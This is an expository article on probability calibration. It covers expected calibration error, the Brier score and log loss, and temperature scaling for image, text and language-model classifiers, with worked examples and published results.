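# Temperature scaling and expected calibration error, from classifiers to language models

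## Calibration and how it is measured

Calibration is the agreement between a predictor's stated confidence and how often it is right. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 60% of the days she gives a 60% chance of rain. A program that labels photographs is calibrated if 80% of the labels it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure of a model's miscalibration, and temperature scaling is a correction that adjusts all of a model's confidences with one fitted number. Both became standard for image and text classifiers after 2017. Researchers have since applied them to language models, the systems behind chatbots, with good results in some settings and poor results in others.

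The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) of the US Weather Bureau sorted 85 forecasts by their stated probability of rain and counted how often rain followed. It rained 7% of the time after forecasts below 0.20, and only 50% of the time after forecasts of 0.80 or more. The forecasts separated wet periods from dry ones, but the high probabilities were much too high.

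### The definition, and what it leaves out

Formally, a predictor is perfectly calibrated when

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

A model is perfectly calibrated if, among all the answers it gives with confidence $p$, the share that are correct is $p$. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, of which about 80 should be correct.

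Calibration is a property of groups of answers, so a single answer is neither calibrated nor miscalibrated. Gopalan and Hu (2025) point out in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* that two forecasters can give 60% and 30% for the same day and both be perfectly calibrated, because each has grouped that day with a different set of other days. Similarly, a predictor of disease risk can be calibrated over a whole population but very inaccurate for patients with a particular medical history, if those patients are few.

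Calibration does justify acting on the predicted probability. In Gopalan and Hu's example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day incurs a loss of 0.1, and being caught in the rain without one incurs a loss of 0.9. If the chance of rain is $p$, the expected loss is $0.1(1-p)$ with the umbrella and $0.9p$ without it, so carrying it is at least as good whenever $p$ is at least 0.1. Someone who has only a calibrated forecast can apply that threshold directly, even if a better forecaster could have told her more about the day.

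Calibration is distinct from accuracy, the share of answers that are right. A model that is right 90% of the time but always claims 0.99 confidence is accurate and miscalibrated. A model can also be calibrated but uninformative. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, give the example of a model that outputs 0.5 for every image in a set that is half dogs and half cats. It is perfectly calibrated, but its output doesn't help tell the dogs from the cats. Similarly, a model that gets 76% of its answers right and assigns 0.76 to each is calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. Both of these models lack what forecasters call sharpness, the degree to which forecasts concentrate on particular outcomes. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe the aim of forecasting as maximizing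 sharpness while staying calibrated.

### Where a model's probabilities come from

A classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of $K$ classes, does not compute probabilities directly. Its last layer produces one raw score per class, $z_1, \dots, z_K$. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

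For example, logits of 2, 1, 0 and 0 for four classes become probabilities of about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. The model predicts the first class, and its probability, 0.61, is the top-label confidence. Most work on calibration is restricted to this number, but the other probabilities can matter too. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic system that assigns 50% to a benign tumour and 10% to an aggressive cancer, where a doctor would also want the 10% to be trustworthy.

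A language model is a classifier of this kind whose classes are tokens, which are words and pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a logit for each of the tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary, and softmax converts these logits into probabilities for the next token. To write, the software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. In an example from Stanford University lecture slides, the prompt asks who wrote *The Origin of Species*. The software selects "Charles", and after that word is added to the text, "Darwin" becomes the most probable continuation.

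The software can pick tokens in several ways. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.2 comes up one time in five. The slides of the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* lecture show both methods continuing "The city of Paris is". Greedy decoding produces "the capital of France", and unrestricted sampling produces "accordion Tuesday gravel". Users control this variety with the sampling temperature, a number $T$ that divides every logit before the softmax. In the example above, $T = 2$ lowers the top probability from 0.61 to 0.43, and $T = 0.5$ raises it to 0.85. Temperature scaling also divides the logits by $T$, but it fits $T$ to labelled data so that confidence matches accuracy, whereas users set the sampling temperature by hand to suit their taste.

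Developers train these models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which produces a pretrained or base model. Instruction tuning continues the training on pairs of instructions and good responses. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) stresses that the objective at this stage is still next-token prediction, on a much smaller and better set of texts. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the objective to producing responses that score highly under a second model, which is trained to predict human preferences. Everything after pretraining is called post-training.

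### Reliability diagrams and ECE

Calibration cannot be measured exactly on a finite test set. Confidence varies continuously, so the set may contain only one answer with a confidence of, say, 0.8137, which is not enough to estimate how often answers at that confidence are correct. The standard solution is to group answers with similar confidence into bins. Guo and colleagues divide the range from 0 to 1 into $M$ intervals of equal width. For each bin $B_m$, they compute the share of answers that are correct, $\text{acc}(B_m)$, and the average confidence, $\text{conf}(B_m)$.

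A reliability diagram groups answers into bins and plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence. For a perfectly calibrated model, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, since accuracy is lower than confidence, and points above it show underconfidence. The basic diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, so a large departure from the diagonal may be based on only a few cases.

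ECE condenses the diagram into one number and fills that gap by weighting each bin by its size. With $n$ answers in total,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Take a model that has answered 100 questions. It gave 60 answers at confidence 0.95, of which 48 were right, and 40 at confidence 0.55, of which 28 were right. Accuracy in the first bin is 48/60 = 0.80, which is 0.15 below the stated confidence. In the second it is 28/40 = 0.70, which is 0.15 above. So

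$$\text{ECE} = 0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0.15 = 0.15.$$

Because ECE takes the absolute value of the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, overconfidence in one bin doesn't cancel underconfidence in the other. The two nearly cancel in the model's overall averages, where confidence is 0.79 and accuracy is 0.76, so comparing only those averages would hide most of the miscalibration.

Papers report ECE as a fraction or in percentage points, so 0.15 and 15% are the same result. The experimenter chooses the number of bins, and this choice can change the result. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins for their classifiers. *SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses ten for language models on multiple-choice questions, treating the answer options as the classes and leaving the formula otherwise unchanged.

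### Log loss and the Brier score

A model can reach an ECE of zero by always giving its overall accuracy as its confidence, which makes ECE a poor target on its own. Two older measures, the Brier score and log loss, avoid this weakness because they compare each probability with the outcome. Let $y$ be 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not, and let $p$ be the stated probability that it occurs. The Brier score is the squared error $(p - y)^2$. Log loss, also known as negative log-likelihood or cross-entropy, is $-\ln p$ if the event occurs and $-\ln(1-p)$ if it does not. Lower is better for both. They differ most in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. If the event does not occur, a forecast of 0.99 gets a Brier score of 0.98 and a log loss of 4.6, while a forecast of 1 gets a Brier score of 1 and an infinite log loss.

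Both reach their lowest expected value when the forecaster states the true probability. Call that true probability $q$. The event occurs with probability $q$ and fails to occur with probability $1-q$, so the expected Brier score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The forecaster has no influence over the last term, and the first is zero only at $p = q$. For log loss, the expected value is $-q\ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p)$, and its derivative with respect to $p$ is

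$$\frac{p-q}{p(1-p)},$$

which is negative below $q$ and positive above it, so the minimum again lies at $p = q$. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

Some sensible-looking scores fail this test. The table uses an event whose true probability is 0.7 as an example and adds a third candidate, the absolute error $|p-y|$.

| Stated probability | Expected Brier score | Expected log loss | Expected absolute error |
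|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

Under absolute error, a forecaster does best by claiming certainty. Gneiting and Raftery criticize the linear score, which is the probability given to the outcome that occurred, for the same reason. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) write in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that Brier was the first to look for a rule that forecasters could not game by being dishonest. Brier's example covers ten forecasts, with rain on three occasions. He summed the squared errors over both outcomes, rain and no rain, so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are double those in the table. A constant forecast of 0.3 scores 0.42, even though it is perfectly calibrated for those ten occasions, and a constant 0.2 scores 0.44. The actual forecasts, which varied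 from one occasion to the next, did much better, scoring 0.19.

The Brier score combines calibration with sharpness, a classic result that *Proper Calibeating* (2026) traces to Sanders in 1963 and Murphy in 1972. The score is the sum of a calibration part, the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, and a refinement part, which measures how mixed right and wrong answers are within each group of equal confidence. For the 100 answers above, the calibration part is $0.6 \times 0.15^2 + 0.4 \times 0.15^2 = 0.0225$ and the refinement part is $0.6 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.18$, for a total of 0.2025. If the model stated 0.80 and 0.70 instead of 0.95 and 0.55, the calibration part would be zero and the score would fall to 0.18. Stating 0.76 for every answer would give 0.1824. Nearly all of the possible gain therefore comes from correcting the confidences,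 and very little from the model's ability to tell its better answers from its worse ones, which the ECE of 0.15 does not show.

Log loss is also the quantity that pretraining minimises. At each position in the training text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Guo and colleagues cite the standard result that only the true conditional distribution minimises expected log loss. This gives some reason to expect a pretrained model's next-token probabilities to be well calibrated, though a finite model trained on finite data may not reach the minimum. Calibration here also means matching how often a token comes next in the training text, which is not the same as how often a statement is correct.

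### A question with options and the same question without

Suppose a test asks who wrote *On the Origin of Species* and lists four options: (A) Alfred Russel Wallace, (B) Charles Darwin, (C) Thomas Huxley, and (D) Charles Lyell. The experimenter takes the model's logits for the four letters and applies softmax to those alone. If B receives the highest probability, 0.95, that is the top-label confidence. The experimenter checks B against the answer key, then puts the confidence and the result into a bin, as with an image classifier's prediction.

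Without answer options, the model may write "Charles Darwin", "Darwin" or "It was Charles Darwin", and each wording has its own probability, the product of its token probabilities. If "Charles" has probability 0.50 as the first token and "Darwin" has 0.96 after it, that wording gets 0.48 (ignoring the chance that the text continues). "Darwin" alone might get 0.30, with most of the remainder spread over longer sentences that name the same man. The model's confidence in Darwin may be unchanged, yet no single wording has a probability near 0.95. ECE needs one confidence for each answer and one judgment of whether it is correct. The experimenter therefore has to decide which wordings count as the same answer before computing a confidence, and has to judge whether "the naturalist Darwin" is correct without a letter to match against the key.

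## Temperature scaling for classifiers, 2015 to 2017

Temperature scaling is one of several methods that adjust a trained classifier's outputs without changing the classifier itself. The older methods were for binary classifiers, which sort inputs into two classes, such as spam and not spam. Each of these uses labelled examples to fit a function that maps the classifier's raw output to a better probability.

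### Corrections for binary classifiers

Platt (1999) worked with support vector machines, which output a score that is not a probability. A positive score means one class and a negative score means the other. Platt scaling trains the machine first, then fits an S-shaped curve that turns the score $f$ into a probability:

$$P(\text{positive} \mid f) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{Af + B}}.$$

The number $A$ sets how steep the curve is, and $B$ shifts it sideways. Fitting means choosing the pair that minimises log loss on labelled examples. Platt also softened the labels slightly to discourage extreme fits, so with 8 positive examples the target for each is 9/10 instead of 1. Lin, Lin and Weng, in *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, proved that the fitting problem is convex, so any minimum an algorithm finds is global. For neural networks, the score is the logit, and the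 experimenter fits $A$ and $B$ on a validation set of labelled data held back from training.

Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve from score to probability, but the true relation may have a different shape. Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017) note in *Beta calibration* that the curve suits scores that are normally distributed within each class.

*Obtaining Calibrated Probability Estimates from Decision Trees and Naive Bayesian Classifiers* (Zadrozny and Elkan, 2001) presents histogram binning, which assumes no particular curve relating predictions to calibrated probabilities. The experimenter sorts the predictions for the labelled examples, divides them into bins of equal count, and records the share of positives in each bin. That share replaces any later prediction that falls in the bin. If a bin holds 100 examples with predictions between 0.90 and 0.97, and 81 of them are positive, a new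 prediction of 0.93 becomes 0.81. On data from a 1998 data-mining contest, binning significantly improved the probabilities of naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats its input features as independent. Zadrozny and Elkan recommended other methods for decision trees.

In histogram binning, the user picks the number of bins, and the boundaries then stay fixed. Isotonic regression, which the same two researchers applied to calibration in 2002, also fits the boundaries. It finds the step function with the smallest squared error among those that never decrease as the raw score rises. Suppose five examples, in order of rising score, have the labels 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The second and third labels are in the wrong order, so the procedure pools them and gives each example 0.5. The fitted probabilities are then 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The top two examples get a probability of 1 based on only two cases,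 which illustrates why Kull and colleagues call the method prone to overfitting on smaller datasets.

### The origin of ECE

ECE came out of work on binary classifiers. In *Binary Classifier Calibration*, Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2014) sorted predictions into ten bins and compared the share of positives in each bin with the mean predicted probability. They called the weighted average of the gaps ECE and the largest gap maximum calibration error (MCE). They also proved that after histogram binning with $B$ bins and $N$ labelled examples, ECE shrinks towards zero at a rate of $\sqrt{B/N}$, so quadrupling $N$ halves the bound.

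The 2014 definition of ECE used the predicted probability of the positive class. The version in general use today compares top-label confidence with accuracy, which works for any number of classes. The two can differ even with only two classes. For example, a prediction of 0.1 for the positive class falls in a low bin under the 2014 definition but in a high bin under the later one, which treats it as 0.9 confidence in the negative class.

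The usual citation for ECE is the follow-up paper, *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht, 2015). It introduced Bayesian Binning into Quantiles (BBQ), which averages over many histogram binnings with different numbers of bins, giving more weight to those that fit the data better. In one experiment, on simulated data with two classes that no straight line can separate, a support vector machine with a curved boundary classified 99% of the test points correctly but had an ECE of 0.14. Histogram binning reduced the ECE to 0.01, and isotonic regression and BBQ reduced it to 0.00 after rounding, but Platt scaling raised it to 0.15.

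A second support vector machine, restricted to straight boundaries, did no better than chance. Isotonic regression raised its ECE from 0.28 to 0.35, while BBQ lowered it to 0.03. Isotonic regression failed because it assumes that the chance of the positive class rises with the score, which was not true here. Naeini and colleagues report that real data often violate this assumption too.

### Why newer networks were overconfident

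In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks were typically well calibrated on binary tasks. Guo and colleagues showed that by 2017 this was no longer true of the networks then in use. They compared two image classifiers, a five-layer LeNet (a 1998 design) and a 110-layer ResNet (a 2016 design), on CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in 100 classes. LeNet misclassified 44.9% of the test images and had an ECE of 4.85%. The ResNet misclassified 27.8%, but its ECE was 16.53%. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy, while the ResNet's was far above its accuracy.

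These two networks differ in many ways, so the team then varied one feature at a time:

- Depth and width: they added layers to a ResNet with 64 filters per layer, and separately added filters to a 14-layer ResNet. ECE grew substantially in both cases, even where the larger network made fewer mistakes.
- Batch normalisation, a technique that stabilises training by keeping the signals inside the network in a steady range: adding it to a six-layer network made accuracy slightly better and calibration worse. This held across the training settings they tried.
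- Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that restrains overfitting: they trained the 110-layer ResNet with different amounts of it. Calibration continued to improve as they increased the penalty, well past the amount that gave the best accuracy.

By then, designers had moved towards deeper and wider networks, more batch normalisation and less weight decay. Each change tended to improve accuracy and worsen calibration, though Guo and colleagues say they cannot claim causality for these trends.

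They do offer a mechanism. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can lower its training log loss further only by becoming more confident. To see what this does on new images, suppose a network raises its top-label confidence from 0.90 to 0.99 on every image. Each correct prediction then lowers the log loss by 0.095. On each wrong prediction, the probability left for the other classes shrinks tenfold. If the true class shrinks in proportion, the log loss rises by $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$. On the training images, almost all of them correct, the total falls. On 100 test images with 73 correct, the total changes by

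$$-73 \times 0.095 + 27 \times 2.30 \approx +55,$$

so the average test log loss rises by 0.55 although accuracy is unchanged.

A 110-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 overfitted log loss without overfitting classification error. At epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the experimenters cut the learning rate, and both test error and test log loss dropped immediately. Log loss then rose again, while error fell from 29% to 27%. Choosing the stopping point by accuracy would therefore have selected an overconfident network.

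Overfitting may not fully explain overconfidence. In *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*, Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023) cite theoretical work in which simple regression models are overconfident even with fewer parameters than training examples.

### Fitting one temperature

Temperature scaling is Platt scaling cut down to a single number and extended to any number of classes. It takes four steps:

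1. Train the classifier as usual and freeze its weights.
2. Run it on a held-out labelled set, and store the logits and the correct label for each example.
3. Find the $T > 0$ that minimises the average log loss on that set when softmax receives $z_k/T$ in place of each logit $z_k$.
4. For every new input, divide the logits by this $T$, apply softmax, and report the largest probability as the confidence.

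Take a classifier with four classes that produces the logits 4, 2, 1 and 1 for some image.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability at $T = 1$ | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Logit divided by 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Probability at $T = 2.5$ | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The confidence falls from 0.81 to 0.49, and the ranking of the classes stays the same. Dividing the logits by a positive number does not reorder them, so temperature scaling cannot change accuracy. All four probabilities approach 0.25 as $T$ grows, and the first approaches 1 as $T$ approaches zero. An overconfident classifier needs $T$ above 1, and an underconfident one needs $T$ below 1. A value of 2.5 is large for an image classifier, though researchers later used it for a language model trained with RLHF.

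Calculus shows what the fit in step 3 achieves. Write $\beta = 1/T$, let $z_{i,k}$ be the logit of class $k$ for example $i$, and let $y_i$ be the correct class. The average log loss over $n$ examples is

$$L(\beta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[\ln \sum_{k} e^{\beta z_{i,k}} - \beta z_{i,y_i}\Bigr],$$

and its derivative is

$$\frac{dL}{d\beta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[\sum_k p_{i,k}\, z_{i,k} - z_{i,y_i}\Bigr],$$

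where $p_{i,k}$ is the probability after scaling. The derivative is zero when the average logit of the correct class equals the average that the scaled probabilities imply. Suppose 100 held-out images all have the logits 4, 2, 1 and 1, and the correct class is the first for 49 of them, the second for 22, and one of the last two for 29. The correct class then has an average logit of $(49 \times 4 + 22 \times 2 + 29 \times 1)/100 = 2.69$. The probabilities at $T = 1$ imply an average of 3.54, which is too high. At $T = 2.5$ they imply 2.68, so the fitted temperature is very close to 2.5.

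This value is easy to find because the loss $L$ is convex in $1/T$. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that its second derivative with respect to $1/T$ is the average variance of the logits under the scaled probabilities, which cannot be negative. They prove that a single best temperature exists as long as the classifier gets at least one held-out example wrong. If it gets every one right, the loss keeps falling as $T$ falls, and fitting pushes confidence towards 100%. With a small held-out set that could happen by luck, so Mattei and Loureiro suggest not allowing $T$ below 1.

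Another sensible way to choose $T$, besides minimizing log loss, is to make average confidence equal accuracy on the held-out set, as Clarté and colleagues did. Across eight combinations of image dataset and network, minimizing log loss gave temperatures from 1.07 to 2.14 and their method gave 1.16 to 2.28, with nearly identical calibration. All the temperatures were above 1, so all the networks were overconfident.

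### Results on images and documents

Guo and colleagues compared temperature scaling with the older methods on image and document classifiers. They extended histogram binning and isotonic regression beyond two classes by splitting a $K$-class problem into $K$ binary problems, each separating one class from the rest, and renormalising the results. They also tried matrix scaling, which replaces the logit vector $\mathbf{z}$ with $\mathbf{W}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}$ and fits every entry of the matrix $\mathbf{W}$ and the vector $\mathbf{b}$. The table gives ECE in percent, with 15 bins, for a selection of their results. The last two rows are for classifying news articles by topic.

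| Dataset and network | Uncorrected | Histogram binning | Isotonic regression | Temperature scaling | Matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, LeNet | 4.85 | 6.48 | 2.35 | 2.02 | 13.24 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 16.53 | 2.66 | 4.99 | 1.26 | 25.49 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 5.48 | 4.36 | 4.77 | 1.86 | did not converge |
| Stanford Cars, ResNet-50 | 4.30 | 1.74 | 4.29 | 2.35 | 10.50 |
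| 20 News, averaging network | 8.02 | 3.60 | 5.52 | 4.11 | 9.10 |
| Reuters, averaging network | 0.85 | 1.75 | 1.15 | 0.91 | 1.58 |

Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, removed more than nine-tenths of the measured calibration error on the CIFAR-100 ResNet. Histogram binning did better on Stanford Cars, a set of photographs of 196 car models, and slightly better on a set of photographed house numbers and on one network for CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100. The paper's claim that temperature scaling beats every other method on the vision tasks is therefore slightly too strong. On 20 News, temperature scaling only halved the error. The Reuters classifier's error was below 1% before scaling, which left little to correct.

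Histogram binning adjusts each class separately, so it can change which class has the highest probability and reduce accuracy, a loss that ECE does not measure. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, it raised ResNet-152's error rate from 22.3% to 48.1%. Temperature scaling left the error rate unchanged at 22.3%.

ECE can also be low when one bin is badly calibrated, because it averages over bins. On a five-class set of film reviews, temperature scaling reduced ECE from 6.71% to 2.56% but raised MCE, the largest gap in any bin, from 27.85% to 44.75%. Guo and colleagues caution that MCE is very sensitive to the choice of bins and poorly suited to small test sets, so this result may depend on a few reviews.

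Matrix scaling includes temperature scaling as a special case, so with unlimited data its log loss would be at least as low. With the data available, it did much worse because it overfit the validation set. For $K$ classes it has $K^2 + K$ parameters, which is 10,100 for CIFAR-100, where the validation set had 5,000 images. For ImageNet it has about a million parameters, and the validation set had 25,000 images. On the CIFAR-100 ResNet, matrix scaling raised ECE and increased the error rate from 27.8% to 38.8%.

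Vector scaling, a restricted version of matrix scaling with one multiplier and one offset per class, performed about as well as temperature scaling. Its fitted multipliers were nearly equal, which is the best evidence in the paper that one number was enough for these networks. The failure of matrix scaling is weaker evidence, because Mattei and Loureiro report that later researchers found it competitive when they regularised it carefully.

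### What is provable about the method

Mattei and Loureiro studied the theoretical properties of temperature scaling. Some of their results are new, and others were already known in other fields. They leave open why such a simple method works as well as it does.

Raising $T$ always spreads out the probabilities for a given input. One measure of spread is entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. In the four-class example, entropy rises from 0.67 at $T = 1$ to 1.25 at $T = 2.5$, out of a maximum of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. Of all the distributions with a given entropy, temperature scaling produces the one closest to the original, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

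Their main new theorem shows that, among corrections that are linear in the logits, such as matrix scaling, temperature scaling is the only one that never changes the predicted class. A more flexible correction must either change some predictions or be nonlinear. This supports using temperature scaling for classifiers that are already accurate, but it does not imply that one temperature will calibrate them.

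A further result is that the logits themselves are unnecessary if the full set of probabilities is available. Raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and dividing by the total gives the same answer:

$$\frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}} = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The guarantee about entropy does not extend to whole texts when software applies a temperature at each token. Mattei and Loureiro give the example of a toy language model that writes two tokens, each 0 or 1. The first token is 1 with probability 0.51. After a 1, the second token is almost equally likely to be 0 or 1, but after a 0 it is almost certain to be another 0. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.5 makes an initial 0 more common, so more texts have a predictable second token. The entropy over complete texts falls from about 1.08 to 1.05, even though each choice becomes more random. A temperature that corrects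 single predictions therefore has no simple relation to the probabilities of whole sentences.

### Assumptions

The results of 2017 depend on conditions that image classification meets so naturally that they are easy to overlook.

- The set of labels is fixed. Softmax divides probability among $K$ known classes, and an answer outside the list cannot receive any.
- Each input has exactly one correct label. The log loss in step 3 needs to know which class was right.
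- The logits, or the full set of probabilities, are available. The top-label confidence alone is not enough when there are more than two classes, because the scaled value depends on how the rest is divided.
- The held-out labelled examples come from the same distribution as the inputs the classifier will meet in use. Guo and colleagues state this assumption outright, and later tests examined what happens when it fails.
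- The errors in confidence run mostly in one direction. A single $T$ either lowers all the top-label confidences or raises them all.

The last condition can fail even on data that meet all the others. In the worked example of ECE, 60 answers had confidence 0.95 and 80% of them were correct, while 40 had confidence 0.55 and 70% were correct. If each question had two options, minimising log loss gives a $T$ of about 2.05. This lowers 0.95 to 0.81, close to the correct 0.80, but it also lowers 0.55 to 0.52, when it should have risen to 0.70. ECE falls from 0.15 to about 0.075, and almost all of the remaining error comes from the 40 answers that the correction made worse. Some researchers have since trained a small network to choose a different $T$ for each input, which can treat the two groups differently but brings back the many parameters that temperature scaling avoids.

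## Later tests of the metric and the method, from 2019

Guo and colleagues evaluated temperature scaling using ECE with 15 bins, on test data from the same source as the data they used to fit $T$. From 2019, other researchers examined both choices. Some showed that ECE can be much too low or much too high depending on how researchers compute it. Others fitted $T$ on one kind of data and tested it on another.

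### How bins hide errors

The 100 answers in the earlier worked example had an ECE of 0.15 with the overconfident and underconfident groups in separate bins. With all the answers in a single bin, ECE is the difference between their average confidence, 0.79, and their accuracy, 0.76, so it falls to 0.03.

Kumar and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, binning can lower the measured error but never raise it. For any choice of bins, they constructed a case where the confidences are too high in half of each bin and too low in the other half, so the binned error is zero even though the true error is at least 0.49.

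They also looked for the effect in a real network, the image classifier VGG16, which has 64.3% accuracy on ImageNet. They recalibrated its top-label confidence with Platt scaling on 20,000 images and measured the error on 25,000 others. With 15 bins, the error was about 0.02. With more bins, it was at least twice that. They measured error as the root of the mean squared gap, but they report similar findings for ECE, which averages absolute gaps. The 15-bin figures from 2017 are therefore probably too low as well.

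### Noise from small samples

Using more bins leaves fewer answers in each, which creates an error in the opposite direction. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model has 50 answers in a bin, all at confidence 0.8. On average 40 will be correct, but by chance the count might be 37 or 44. For $n$ answers at confidence $c$, the expected absolute gap is approximately

$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{n}},$$

which here is $0.8 \times 0.057 \approx 0.045$ (the 0.8 in front is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, from the normal distribution, and has nothing to do with the confidence). If every bin is like this one, the expected ECE is 0.045 for a model with no calibration error at all. Adding more bins of 50 doesn't help, because absolute gaps cannot cancel. Halving the noise takes 200 answers per bin. At the other extreme, with one answer per bin, the gap is 0.2 for each correct answer and 0.8 for each wrong one, and ECE averages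 0.32.

This noise also depends on accuracy. With 50 answers per bin, a perfectly calibrated model shows an expected gap of 0.056 at confidence 0.5 but only 0.025 at 0.95, so the more accurate of two perfectly calibrated models tends to look better calibrated. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, encountered this problem in a group of large ResNets. After temperature scaling, ECE varied almost linearly with error rate, but the number of bins determined whether the line sloped up or down.

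Kumar and colleagues recommend a correction from meteorology, which subtracts the expected contribution of chance from each bin's squared gap:

$$(\text{acc} - \text{conf})^2 - \frac{\text{acc}\,(1-\text{acc})}{n-1}.$$

In the perfectly calibrated bin of 50, the squared gap and the correction both average 0.0032, so the estimate is zero on average. For the 100 answers in the worked example, the correction lowers the root-mean-square gap from 0.15 to 0.137, so chance explains little of that miscalibration. This debiased estimator also needs far less data, because the required sample grows with the square root of the number of bins rather than with the number itself. However, it cannot recover errors that cancel inside a bin, and Kumar and colleagues offer only a heuristic version, without a proof, for ECE's absolute gaps.

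### Variants of ECE

The main variants differ in which probabilities they include and in how they group them.

| Measure | Probabilities included | Grouping |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ECE | Top-label confidence | Bins of equal width |
| ECE with equal-size bins | Top-label confidence | Bins with equal numbers of answers |
| Classwise (static) calibration error | Every class's probability | Equal-width bins for each class, then an average over classes |
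| Adaptive calibration error | Every class's probability | Equal-size bins for each class, then an average over classes |
| Debiased squared error | Either kind | Any bins, minus the expected noise |
| Smooth ECE | One probability per case, such as top-label confidence | No bins; a weighted average over nearby confidences |

*Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) points out that networks are usually very confident, so equal-width bins fill unevenly and one or two bins out of 10 to 20 typically contribute most of the ECE. On CIFAR-10, rankings of recalibration methods were much more consistent across bin counts from 10 to 50 when each bin held the same number of predictions.

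Their other main objection is that ECE ignores every probability except the largest. The classwise version puts the probability of class $k$ into bins for all $N$ inputs and compares it with how often $k$ is the correct label:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_{bk}}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b,k)-\text{conf}(b,k)\bigr|.$$

Here $n_{bk}$ is the number of inputs whose probability for class $k$ falls in bin $b$. With 1,000 classes, almost all of these probabilities are close to zero, and they can outweigh the ones that matter. Nixon and colleagues suggest leaving out any below a threshold such as 0.01.

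The choice of calibration measure can reverse a comparison between methods. One study tested histogram binning on ImageNet both in its ordinary form, which pools all classes, and in a form that fits separate bins for each class.

| Measure | Uncorrected | Ordinary histogram binning | Per-class histogram binning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.067 | 0.015 | 0.083 |
| ECE computed per class | 0.224 | 0.181 | 0.156 |

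Per-class binning is worse than no correction by ordinary ECE but the best of the three by the per-class measure. Each method does best on the measure that shares its assumptions. The same concern applies to temperature scaling. Kumar and colleagues mention work in which it beat vector scaling on top-label calibration but lost to it on per-class measures.

Błasiok and Nakkiran introduced Smooth ECE in 2023 to avoid bins. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), the method averages the difference between outcome and confidence over neighbouring answers, with weights that follow a bell curve. It searches for the width at which the curve's standard deviation equals the resulting error, so the user doesn't have to choose any settings.

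The same name can refer to different calculations. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) reports that a widely used implementation of "static calibration error" computes something different from Nixon and colleagues' definition.

### Distance from calibration

In *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022) proposed that the many calibration measures in use should all approximate the smallest average change to a model's predictions that would make them perfectly calibrated.

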